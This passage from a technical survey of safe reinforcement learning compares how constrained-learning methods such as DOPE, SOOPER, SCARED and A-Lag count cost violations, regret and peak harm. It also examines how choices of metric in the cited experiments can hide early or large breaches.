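The signed violation is therefore the current price divided by the step size. In the example, the price after episode 100 is 0.5, so the signed violation is 0.5/0.05 = 10. Any algorithm that bounds its price also bounds its signed violation, however much the cost varies, but no such relation holds for the clipped violation.

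Efroni and colleagues proved that the signed violation and signed reward regret of a primal-dual algorithm grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, and at least one policy that stays strictly below the budget, known as a Slater policy. Their bound holds at every point in the run, so the agent can't build up a very large excess early and offset it later. However, safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones that come after them.

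### Two ways to stop the cancellation

Efroni and colleagues also proved a $\sqrt{K}$ bound on the clipped totals for methods that don't use a Lagrange multiplier. Before each episode, these methods work out which costs and transition probabilities are consistent with the data. They then choose the policy that would be best under the most favourable of these values. This policy may exceed the real budget, but the error in the estimates limits the excess.

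Each visit to a state narrows the range. After $n$ trials of an action, the error is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \approx 2\sqrt n .$$

The total excess therefore grows like a square root even when safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones. These methods need only some policy that meets the budget, not a Slater policy.

Their drawback is that the agent has to solve a large linear programme before every episode, with about $S^2AH$ unknowns for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion unknowns. A smaller version has $SAH$ unknowns, or a million in this example, but even this is hard to solve for a robot with a camera, which has too many possible observations to list. Practitioners prefer primal-dual algorithms, despite their weaker guarantee, because they avoid this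 planning problem and work with neural networks.

Four years later, Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a sublinear bound on the clipped totals. They add a bonus for choosing actions at random and a term that pulls the price towards zero. In the delivery example, the bonus would make the robot choose its route at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the price. At some price it takes each route half the time, with an expected cost of exactly 5. The second term damps the price's swings, so the price can settle near that level. Both additions slightly distort the original problem, so Müller and colleagues make them weaker when the agent has more episodes ahead.

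With high probability, the clipped reward regret and clipped violation of their algorithm are at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$ for any number of constraints. Like Efroni and colleagues, they assume finitely many states and a Slater policy. The settings in their theorem depend on that policy's margin below the budget and on the total number of episodes, so a user would have to know both at the start.

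The rate is only just sublinear. Halving the average excess per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes under a bound of $K^{0.93}$, compared with four times as many under $\sqrt{K}$. Müller and colleagues think that a better analysis could improve the rate, and their simulation results were better than expected from the theorem.

Those simulations used a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the damped version settled. Changing the step size changed how fast the ordinary algorithm oscillated but did not make the oscillations smaller. Which algorithm did better depended on the measure, with the ordinary one ahead on the signed totals and the damped one ahead on the clipped totals. Müller and colleagues chose their settings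 by trial because the damped version's advantage would have taken many episodes to appear with the theorem's settings.

The clipped total can miss harm from individual episodes because it is calculated from each policy's expected cost. If the damped robot ends up tossing a fair coin between the routes, its clipped violation stops growing, yet half of its episodes still cost 10, the same share as for the oscillating robot. Someone who lives on the fast route would notice little difference between the two, except that the oscillating robot's trips follow a regular pattern. Clipping prevents a safe policy from cancelling an unsafe one, but a safe episode can still cancel an unsafe one under the same policy. To detect that, a researcher has to calculate the excess from each episode's actual cost, which gives both robots 5 for every trip on the fast route.

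### Keeping every policy within the budget

Müller and colleagues point out that an agent without prior knowledge has to try an action at least once to find out that the action is unsafe, so it can't avoid all violations. Researchers who require every policy used during learning to meet the budget, such as Vignola and colleagues, therefore give the agent some knowledge before it starts.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, along with that policy's expected cost. The agent follows the baseline for an initial period and records what happens, then begins to choose its own policies. It raises the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that a policy counts as safe only if it would meet the budget under unfavourable assumptions. It also raises the estimated reward of those actions, so that the higher cost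 estimates don't stop it from exploring. As the agent collects data, both adjustments shrink and more policies count as safe.

With high probability, all the policies that DOPE uses have an expected cost within the budget, and the reward regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$. The agent pays for this in time. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the initial period is of the order of

$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d - d_b)^2}$$

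episodes, where $d_b$ is the baseline's expected cost. If the budget is 25, a baseline that costs 20 requires an initial period 16 times as long as one that costs 5, because it leaves a quarter of the room for exploration.

In one of Bura and colleagues' simulated tasks, a media player requests fast or slow service at each of 10 steps and may use fast service for no more than 5 of them on average. The expression above gives about 550,000 episodes for this small problem, which has 21 states and 2 actions, before constants and logarithms. In the simulations, DOPE never violated the constraint, while the method from Efroni and colleagues violated it substantially. That method also learned the media task fastest, because it could exceed the budget. OptPess-LP, an earlier zero-violation method, was so conservative that it kept returning to the baseline for long stretches and learned much more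 slowly than DOPE.

Bura and colleagues obtained their baselines by solving the true problem with a fifth of the budget. A real user couldn't do this, because it requires already knowing what the agent is supposed to learn. The choice of baseline had only a moderate effect. Baselines closer to the budget gave somewhat lower regret even though they lengthen the initial period, perhaps because they also perform better during it.

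DOPE needs a finite list of states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots with continuous positions and speeds. Its method, SOOPER, also starts from a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or stored data. This policy must be safe in every environment the agent's initial model allows. The theory also assumes known limits on how abruptly the environment, rewards and costs can change.

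SOOPER checks the budget at every step. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took its next action and then handed over to the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent acts; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and the estimate is 10. An agent that has accumulated a cost of 12 may act, since the sum is 22, but one that has accumulated 16 must hand over. (The paper also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.) The agent tries riskier behaviour in its learned model, where accidents cause no real harm, and each simulated attempt ends where the cautious policy would have taken over.

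Vignola and colleagues' method relies on a safe starting policy and a rough model with a known limit on its error. It randomly samples possible environments from the model and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened budget in all of them. The argument works if at least one sample is close to the real environment. To make this 95% likely in a system with one state variable, the theory requires at least 21 samples when the error limit is 2 and about 8,900 when it is 4, not counting the further samples needed for precision. Each additional state variable makes the number grow faster. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

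The two 2026 methods treat cost the same way but differ in what they guarantee about reward. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret, so poor returns during learning count against the agent. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes, regardless of the agent's returns during learning. Both groups report safe learning in simulation, including Safety Gym tasks, and on physical robots. The larger experiments used neural networks in place of the statistical models in the theorems. The guarantees apply to these networks only to the extent that their estimates of their own uncertainty are accurate, so the evidence for safety in those experiments is empirical.

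All three guarantees concern expected episode cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget. The guarantees themselves also have a small chance of failing. With the error probability set to 1%, DOPE's theorem allows up to a 5% chance that at least one policy exceeds the budget.

Zero violation also does not mean zero cost. A Point robot in Safety Gym that uses its full budget in every training episode has zero violation, even though it takes 250,000 unsafe steps. These methods limit expected cumulative cost to $Kd$, a ceiling that holds from the first episode but is only as strict as the budget.

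The count of zero violations also depends on when counting begins. If the baseline policy or the rough model came from data collected on a real machine, the total leaves out any harm done while collecting that data. Simulation avoids this harm, but the guarantee then depends on correctly bounding how much the simulator differs from the real environment.

### A regret of 15,382 over 15,552 episodes

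A sublinear bound describes how a total grows in the long run, and the total in an actual experiment can behave differently. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, study a primal-dual agent that also has to learn which features of its observations matter. They add up signed violations across episodes and clip only the final sum at zero, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. They prove that this violation and the reward regret both grow at most like $K^{3/4}$.

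The test environment was a simulated combination lock. The agent sees noisy images and has to choose "forward" at every step to reach the end of a chain, where it earns a reward of 1. Another action is hazardous and costs 1, and a third leaves the agent where it is, with no reward or cost. The best policy earns 1 per episode. In the eight-step version, the agent's estimated cumulative regret was 15,382 over 15,552 episodes, or 0.99 per episode. It therefore opened the lock about 170 times, or once in every 91 attempts.

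An agent that never moved would have had a regret of 15,552 and no violation. Over the whole run, Liu and colleagues' agent earned about 1% of the possible reward and had a cumulative violation of 207. Yet the best reward it reached during training averaged 0.69 over five runs, higher than any of the four methods they compared it with. The agent evidently learned something useful, but its best performance is a poor measure of how it did over the rest of its lifetime. CPO had the lowest violation, 102, but its best reward was only 0.012.

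The published margin of error on the regret, ±942, is hard to explain. No run can have a regret above 15,552, because the reward is never negative, so five runs that average 15,382 can have a standard error of at most about 170. Either the margin isn't a standard error or one of the figures is wrong. Even at the bottom of the published range, the average shortfall would be 0.93 per episode.

Liu and colleagues say that these numbers don't confirm the $K^{3/4}$ rate. They couldn't, because the bound also contains the factor $H^3 d^2 |\mathcal{A}|^{3/2}$, where $d$ is now the number of learned features and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. With 8 steps, 64 features and 3 actions, this factor is about 11 million. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be about 15 billion, while the regret can't exceed 15,552. The bound would fall below the maximum possible regret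 only after some $10^{28}$ episodes. The experiments also used a simpler way of learning features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Liu and colleagues also state which part of the agent's experience counts toward their regret and violation totals. In each round, the algorithm they analyse runs its current policy once and makes two further trips to every step of the episode to collect data. Only the policy run counts toward these totals. With eight steps per episode, the 16 uncounted trips make up 90% of the agent's steps, and each ends with an action chosen completely at random.

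## Adapting to a new task after deployment: in-context learning experiments, 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents described so far learn by adjusting a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. With in-context reinforcement learning, a developer trains a network on many related tasks and then fixes its weights. On a new task, the network's input includes a record of the situations it has met there, the actions it took, and the rewards and costs that followed. This record grows at every step and carries over from one episode to the next, so the network can act differently in its tenth episode than in its first with the same weights. Maass's simulated floor layers adapted in a similar way, through a record of pain.

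Suppose a robot has to find a goal in a room full of obstacles it can't see. In the first episode it bumps into one, which adds that position and a cost of 1 to the record of its experience. In the second episode, a well-trained network steers the robot around that spot without being retrained. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this kind of adaptation needs only the equipment to run a network, not to train one. The usual explanation is that the network acquired a learning algorithm during training and runs it each time it processes the record. This is still a hypothesis, though it has theoretical support.

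Testing a finished agent is complicated when its weights are fixed but its behavior still depends on its record of past episodes. Testing the network with an empty record shows how it behaves in episode 1, and testing the same weights with a record of 50 episodes shows how it behaves in episode 51. The learning phase also begins again whenever the network starts work somewhere new with an empty record. If a company installs it this way in 1,000 homes, the costs of the first few episodes occur 1,000 times.

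### A budget for every episode

Moeini and colleagues describe their paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, as the first study of safety in in-context reinforcement learning. If $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the return and cost of episode $k$ on a new task, $d$ the budget and $\theta$ the network's weights, their objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \;\text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

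Both parts of this objective cover the whole lifetime of $K$ episodes. An agent that learns slowly loses return in each poor episode, and it can't make up for a reckless first episode by being cautious in the tenth. The first episode is the hardest because the agent knows nothing about the new layout, but its expected cost must already be within the budget. It can stay within the budget only by relying on general habits from its training, such as exploring less when little of the budget remains. The network therefore receives the remaining budget as an input at every step.

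Moeini and colleagues call their training method SCARED. It puts a price on cost, like the primal-dual algorithms of the previous section, but charges the price only in episodes that exceed the budget. After each round, the price changes according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta \max_k\,(\mathbb{E}[C_k] - d)\big).$$

If three episodes have expected costs of 8, 4 and 1 and the budget is 5, the average is within the budget, but the penalty on cost still rises because the first episode exceeds the budget by 3. Episodes under the budget therefore can't offset episodes over it. Moeini and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that if training converges, it converges to a policy that solves the problem, but they don't prove that it converges. Because training takes place on the training tasks, the proof also can't guarantee safety on different tasks.

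The experiments use five simulated tasks. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, and it incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. Two others use the Point and Car robots from Safety Gym without the sensors that would detect goals and hazards at a distance. In the last two, the robots HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward by running and incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit that varies from task to task.

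For the dark room and the two navigation tasks, the researchers placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. Earlier work placed goals at random across the map, so a network could handle a new goal by interpolating between nearby goals seen in training. In these tests, the network must handle layouts that were rare in training.

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation, or Safe AD, trains a network to imitate the complete learning history of another algorithm, here PPO-Lagrangian, in the hope that it will learn how to improve. Unlike Safe AD, MAML with a cost penalty and SafeMeta change their weights on each new task. SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, and it outperformed the other methods. Safe AD learned more slowly in the dark room,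 and in Ant its cost rose and its return fell as the record grew. SafeMeta earned high returns on the running tasks but didn't reduce its cost.

The paper also varies the budget and plots two lifetime measures, total return over all episodes and peak episode cost. SCARED's total return increased with the budget in every environment. Its peak cost stayed close to the budget, and nearly all episodes were within it. Peak cost is a more suitable measure than average cost for a method meant to be safe in every episode, because the average could be low even if the first episode was very bad.

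These lifetimes begin after training. In the dark room, SCARED trained for about a million steps, whereas a test lifetime of 50 episodes lasts at most 1,500 steps. The results exclude training costs, which would matter if the training took place in real rooms.

### What happens when the count starts at episode 3

The choice of starting point also matters within the test lifetime. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety check, called a shield, to a SCARED agent. At each step, the shield estimates the cost that would follow from each of several possible actions. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the agent becomes less likely to choose that action. For example, if an action is predicted to exceed the budget by 2, its weight is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

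Their constraint is weaker than SCARED's because it requires only the average cost over all $K$ episodes to stay within the budget, so a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. On two of the tasks, the shielded agent began with higher costs than SCARED alone but had lower costs later. For these two tasks, the researchers average only from the episode where the shielded agent first became the safer one. A separate experiment, in which they varied the budget, includes every episode.

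| Task | Episodes in the first comparison | Cost reduction, first comparison | Cost reduction, all episodes, varied budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | all | 47% | 44% |
| Ant | all | 74% | 74% |
| HalfCheetah | all | 81% | 81% |
| Point | from episode 3 | 25% | 2% |
| Car | from episode 2 | 20% | 1% |

The results of the two experiments closely match on the three tasks where both count every episode. They differ on the two tasks where the first comparison leaves out the start, which suggests that early costs offset nearly all of the later reduction in cost. In Car, the difference appears to come from a single episode.

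The shield was still useful on those tasks, because it raised total return over the full lifetime by 36% in Point and 10% in Car at about the same cost. But the claim that it made Car 20% safer holds only if the first episode is excluded.

### Return at the end, cost throughout

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, reports one measure of final return and three of lifetime cost. The final return is the average return of the last three episodes. The cost measures, taken over all $K$ episodes, are the average episode cost, the violation rate (the share of episodes that exceed the budget) and the average excess cost. A lifetime is 50 episodes in the dark room, 20 in the navigation tasks and 10 in the running tasks.

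There is a good argument for reporting final-episode performance together with cumulative cost. A buyer wants to know what the robot can do once it has adapted and how much harm it did while adapting. "Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments" makes much the same choice. However, these two measures leave out any return lost during adaptation, which the owner of a home robot may also care about.

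Kwon and colleagues compare two main methods. The first is a new version of Safe AD, which imitates a purpose-built teacher instead of PPO-Lagrangian. The teacher searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, taking more risks when more of the budget is left, and then uses what it has found. Its histories include violations, and in the Car task its weaker version exceeded the budget in a third of its episodes.

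The second method, A-Lag, adds a price on cost that changes after deployment. A small extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action $a$, and the agent chooses the action with probability proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(a)\, e^{-\lambda_k \hat c(a)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the network would otherwise give it. The price starts at zero and changes after each episode by

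$$\eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in training. It can't fall below zero or rise above a fixed ceiling. In the dark room, $\eta$ is 1 and $d_{\max}$ is 15. With a budget of 5, a first episode that costs 8 raises the price to 0.2, and a second that costs 2 brings it back to zero. Because the price is always zero in the first episode, it can't reduce the cost of that episode at all.

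They also tested the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which chooses actions to match a requested return and cost but wasn't designed to adapt over repeated episodes. Each method's results below are averages over three separately trained networks.

| Task | Method | Final return | Average cost | Violation rate | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.229 | 0.60 |
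| DarkRoom | A-Lag | 0.832 | 3.45 | 0.180 | 0.39 |
| DarkRoom | CDT | 0.010 | 2.14 | 0.108 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 0.239 | 20.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 |
| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 0.364 | 40.5 |

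In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's final return is 11.8 higher than Safe AD's, but their average returns over all ten episodes are nearly equal, at 242.6 for A-Lag and 242.5 for Safe AD. A-Lag must therefore have earned about 5 less per episode in the first seven. If its lead at the end persists, A-Lag is the better choice for anyone who will use the robot for more than ten episodes.

Both lifetime average returns are well above the final returns, which is unusual for learning agents. In the first episode, the robot hasn't yet learned the speed limit, so it runs too fast and collects more reward. Once it has adapted, its cost and its return are both lower. The lifetime return therefore includes reward that the robot collected by breaking the limit. In this task, the final return is a better guide to how much reward a robot can collect within the limit, while the lifetime cost shows how much it sped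 while adapting.

### Rare large breaches and frequent small ones

In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, in 18.4% of episodes compared with 35.6%. Yet the two methods had almost the same average excess cost, 2.23 and 2.17. The average excess cost is the violation rate multiplied by the average size of a violation. A-Lag's violations averaged about 12 over the budget and Safe AD's about 6:

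$$0.184 \times 12.1 \approx 2.23, \qquad 0.356 \times 6.1 \approx 2.17 .$$

The opposite happened in HalfCheetah, where A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD but by about 13 each time, compared with 20.

If harm is proportional to the cost above the budget, the two methods are about equally safe in Ant. If small overruns do little damage and large ones break something, Safe AD is safer, even though it exceeds the budget twice as often. If any overrun shuts the system down, A-Lag is safer, because only the frequency of overruns matters.

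Each test lifetime in the running tasks had its own budget, drawn uniformly from 0 to 15, so the average budget was 7.5. Safe AD's average cost in Ant was only 5.55, but it still exceeded its budget in more than a third of its episodes. Earlier papers on safe in-context learning evaluated safety by average episode cost, which would have hidden most of these violations, so Kwon and colleagues added the other two measures.

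They also ran A-Lag with its price held at zero, which shows how much the price contributed. In Ant, the price lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised the average excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23 and the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. The price penalises cost but can still increase it, because it applies only to the predicted cost of the next step. An action with a low predicted cost can lead to a position from which later costs are higher.

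Most of A-Lag's apparent advantage over Safe AD in Ant existed before the price had any effect. With the price at zero, A-Lag's average cost was 2.0 lower than Safe AD's and its return was 62 lower. The two networks were expected to behave alike at this setting because both learn to choose actions from the same training objective. Kwon and colleagues say that such differences can come from chance variation in training. With only three networks per method, the results are better evidence that the measures can disagree than of which method is safer. A-Lag also had the lower average cost in only 16 of 25 further comparisons with different mixtures of training data.

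The agent's limited memory may also explain why Safe AD's violation rate in Ant rose again after falling in the second episode. Safe AD's network trained on stretches of 400 steps, or two full episodes, so it may have lost access to a first episode with many violations. A-Lag's violation rate stayed low, and its penalty weight carries some information from earlier episodes, however old. Kwon and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

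### An agent that never finds the goal

CDT never learned the dark-room task. Its final return was 0.010, compared with 0.894 for Safe AD, yet it had the lowest average cost and the lowest violation rate of the three methods. An agent that ignores the goal has less reason to cross unfamiliar ground, so it meets fewer obstacles. Anyone who ranked the methods by either measure would choose the one that does nothing useful. (The comparison isn't a fair test of CDT itself, because Kwon and colleagues used a modified version and didn't tune its training separately.)

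This is the inactivity objection to scoring agents by cost. The older version of Safe AD, trained on PPO-Lagrangian's histories, is an even clearer example. In HalfCheetah, it had a cost of exactly zero but a negative return in every episode. Similarly, in Safety Gym, the Doggo robot had a low cost rate under PPO-Lagrangian but never learned to walk to its goal.

The objection applies equally to costs measured at the end of training. In most of the later dark-room episodes, CDT still exceeded its budget less often and by less than the other two methods, so a test of the last three episodes would also have favoured it. The objection is therefore to reporting cost without return, whichever part of the lifetime the cost covers.

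One remedy is to compare costs only among agents that reach a required return. Another is to divide the cost by the useful work done. Kwon and colleagues' two navigation tasks allow a rough calculation of this ratio, because the final return in those tasks is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

| Task | Method | Average cost | Final success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
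| Point | Safe AD | 10.04 | 0.173 | 58 |
| Point | A-Lag | 9.69 | 0.164 | 59 |
| Point | CDT | 16.98 | 0.326 | 52 |
| Car | Safe AD | 14.77 | 0.489 | 30 |
| Car | A-Lag | 11.80 | 0.461 | 26 |
| Car | CDT | 20.97 | 0.468 | 45 |

The last column is only approximate because it divides a cost over all 20 episodes by a success rate over the last three. By this ratio, CDT goes from the highest cost to the lowest in Point but remains the worst method in Car. The ratio makes sense if a fixed number of jobs has to be done and a robot that fails will be sent again. But it permits unlimited harm as long as output rises in proportion. A robot's deliveries to other people don't compensate someone it hits, so a budget on total cost is still necessary to protect that person.

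A harder version of the objection is specific to learning. An agent has to explore before it can do its job, exploration incurs costs, and a strict limit on those costs may prevent it from ever learning. SCARED's results fit this, since its total return rose with its budget. But safety under a strict budget doesn't always require a low return. With a budget near 1 in the dark room, SCARED's total return stayed below 10, while the shielded version in Kwon and colleagues' shielding paper exceeded 40 and kept its average cost within the same budget. Much of SCARED's loss under a strict budget therefore came from unnecessary caution.

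### Counting catastrophes

Researchers counted harm during adaptation before they studied it with in-context learning. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare their problem to driving a rental car for the first time. An experienced driver starts slowly, makes wide turns and learns how the car responds. Their agent trains in simulated environments where accidents don't matter, then has a few episodes to adapt to an unfamiliar environment while avoiding real accidents.

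CARL learns several models of the possible effects of an action. Their predictions differ when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. Before acting, CARL scores each possible sequence of actions by its predicted reward minus a penalty for the chance of catastrophe, which it estimates from the share of models that predict one. CARL keeps training the models during adaptation, so its weights change, unlike those of the in-context agents.

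Zhang and colleagues report the total number of catastrophes during adaptation alongside the highest reward reached in any episode, averaged over ten runs. On a simulated running robot with a disabled foot, CARL reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. Two other methods both reached nearly 1,200, but one of them, RARL, had a catastrophe in every episode. In the hardest driving test, with a car twice as wide as any used in training, only CARL completed the turn, while the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode.

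A count of catastrophes is easy to understand and suits accidents that are about equally bad. But in these tests a catastrophe ends the episode, so an agent can have at most one per episode. When Zhang and colleagues asked the agents to balance a pole much longer than those in training, nearly all of the methods failed in almost every one of ten episodes. The counts couldn't distinguish the methods, although CARL kept the pole up for more steps before each failure. A cost rate per step would have shown the difference.

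The average of the last three episodes, which Kwon and colleagues use, is a better guide to later performance than the highest reward, which can come from one lucky episode.

### When the environment keeps changing

In all of these experiments, the new task stays the same while the agent adapts to it. If the task keeps changing, the costs of adaptation recur. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* studies agents that change their weights as they go through a sequence of tasks. One of its simulated robots is a HalfCheetah that loses a leg, has it repaired and later loses another, with a speed limit throughout. Conditions change every million steps, and five of the eight stages repeat an earlier condition.

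An agent that has forgotten an earlier condition has to relearn it and may incur the same costs again. The paper's total cost during training includes these repeated costs. The paper finds that existing methods generally fail to stay within the safety limits while remembering earlier tasks. Two methods that discourage changes to important weights partly reduced this conflict.

The paper's constraint limits only the expected cost, so it allows individual violations, even though the paper argues that even brief violations during adaptation are unacceptable in a physical system. The agent is also told when each change occurs. A robot that had to detect a broken leg itself would probably incur further costs before it began to adapt.

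Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, focuses on the period just after each change, when an agent may cause a burst of accidents even if it eventually adapts well. If an agent has 10 violations in the 100 steps after each change and none at other times, and a change occurs every 10,000 steps, its violation rate is 0.1% over its lifetime but 10% in those 100 steps. Anyone deciding whether to keep people away from a robot after a change needs the second figure.

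Tomashevskiy's method tries to predict these periods. A network summarises recent conditions as a point in an abstract space and forecasts where that point will be a few updates later. The distance between the two, $A_t$, represents how much adaptation the agent will need. The method compares this with $C_{\text{adapt}}$, a threshold set from the size of earlier changes after which the agent recovered safely in training:

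$$\rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C_{\text{adapt}}} .$$

When $\rho_t$ exceeds 1, the method treats the change as too large for ordinary learning. It then lowers the risk threshold at which it replaces an action with the safest one available. It can also add a risk penalty to the reward the agent learns from.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness change. Over ten runs of 20,000 steps, the main benefit was fewer violations in short windows around each change. Blocking actions did more to limit the worst episodes, and the penalty further reduced violations after a change.

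Both of these studies took place entirely in simulation, as did the in-context experiments and Zhang and colleagues' tests. Simulators issue a cost signal whenever something goes wrong, and all of these methods rely on that signal to adapt. A real robot that knocks over a vase behind it may receive no signal, and then neither its record nor its measured lifetime cost will include the accident.

The traffic in Tomashevskiy's main experiment also changes unusually fast. Conditions have a 50% chance of switching at each step, so they last two steps on average. A window of five steps after each switch would cover about 97% of the run, which makes violations after a change hard to distinguish from violations in general. Two steps are also too few for an agent to learn much about new conditions. The experiment is better evidence about driving cautiously in constantly changing traffic than about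 recovering from a lasting change.

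## An unknown system that must not overshoot: low regret with unbounded harm

A pressure vessel can run slightly off its target pressure for years without damage, but one large overshoot may burst it. For a system like this, the peak matters more than any total. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, preprint, August 2026) works out the smallest peak that a learning controller can guarantee, and proves that a controller can have very low regret with no limit on its peak.

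### Why one spike is unavoidable

The system is about as simple as a learning problem can be. Its state $x_t$ is a single number, such as the distance from the target pressure, and it starts at 0. At each step,

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's adjustment and $w_t$ is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The number $a$ is fixed and lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The controller knows $\Delta$ and sees the state exactly, but it doesn't know $a$. If $a$ is 3 and the controller does nothing, any error triples at the next step. The peak is the largest value of $|x_t|$ over the whole run.

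A controller that knew $a$ would set $u_t = -a\,x_t$. This cancels the first term and leaves only the disturbance, so the state would never exceed 1. Ho proves that without this knowledge, the smallest peak any controller can guarantee against the worst $a$ and the worst disturbances is

$$1 + \Delta .$$

For $\Delta = 3$ the peak is 4, of which 1 comes from the disturbance and 3 from not knowing $a$.

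The controller can learn about $a$ only when the state is nonzero. Its own adjustment is known, so it can calculate $a\,x_t + w_t$ after each step. The disturbance $w_t$ could have been anything from −1 to 1, which leaves a range of width $2/|x_t|$ for $a$. For example, a state of 100 narrows $a$ to a range of width 0.02.

With $\Delta = 3$, the worst case starts with the state at 0 and the controller doing nothing at the first step. A disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1, which reveals nothing about $a$ because $a$ was multiplied by zero. When the controller next acts, $a$ could still be 3 or −3. Pushing up by 1 could take the state to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and pushing down by 1 could take it to −5. The controller's best choice is to do nothing, and the state can then reach 4.

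If the state spikes from 1 to 4 with no adjustment, then $a + w = 4$, which is possible only if $a = 3$ and $w = 1$. Since $a$ is now known exactly, the controller can keep the state within 1 from then on.

A smaller spike reveals less about $a$, but it also does less damage at the next step. If the state goes from 1 to 2, $a$ must be between 1 and 3. Ho's controller always estimates $a$ as the midpoint of the remaining range, here 2, so it pushes by −4. Its estimate is wrong by at most 1, so the next state is at most 1 × 2 + 1 = 3. The proof shows that this rule keeps every later state within $1 + \Delta$ too.

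### Why probing makes the peak worse

Suppose the controller explores by pushing by 1 at the first step, to learn about $a$ sooner. A disturbance of 1 in the same direction takes the state to 2, and the controller still knows nothing about $a$. If $a$ is 3 and the next disturbance is also 1, the state reaches 7 instead of 4. In general, a first probe of size $\eta$ raises the worst-case peak to at least

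$$1 + (1 + \eta)\Delta .$$

The unknown $a$ multiplies the probe's effect one step before the probe provides any information.

A controller that explores for a while and then commits to a fixed estimate does no better. For $\Delta \ge 1$, its worst-case peak is at least $1 + 2\Delta$, or 7 in this example. If the controller never pushes by more than 1 when the state is zero, this peak has no limit, because the disturbance can cancel each push. The state then stays at zero, and the controller eventually commits to an estimate based on no data.

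Optimism, which Efroni and colleagues used for learning under a budget, doesn't help either. An optimistic controller would assume the value of $a$ that allows the lowest peak, but the lowest possible peak is the same for every known value of $a$, so the controller has to break the tie in some other way. If it always picks an end of the range instead of the midpoint, the peak can reach at least $4\Delta - 1$, or 11.

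### Low regret with no limit on the peak

Regret here is the controller's total cost minus that of a controller that knows $a$. Ho first assigns a cost of 1 to every step where the state is larger than 1 plus a small margin. The informed controller never incurs this cost.

We can add probes to the controller with the best possible peak at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last and growing without limit. A probe sends the state far from zero, but a state that large reveals $a$ very precisely, so the controller soon brings it back. Each probe adds at most 3 to the regret. In a million steps there are 19 probes, so the regret is at most 57 plus a fixed amount from early learning. If each probe time is the square of the one before (4, 16, 256, 65,536), there are only four probes in a million steps. Spacing the probes further apart can make the regret grow as slowly as we like,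 but the peak still eventually exceeds any limit.

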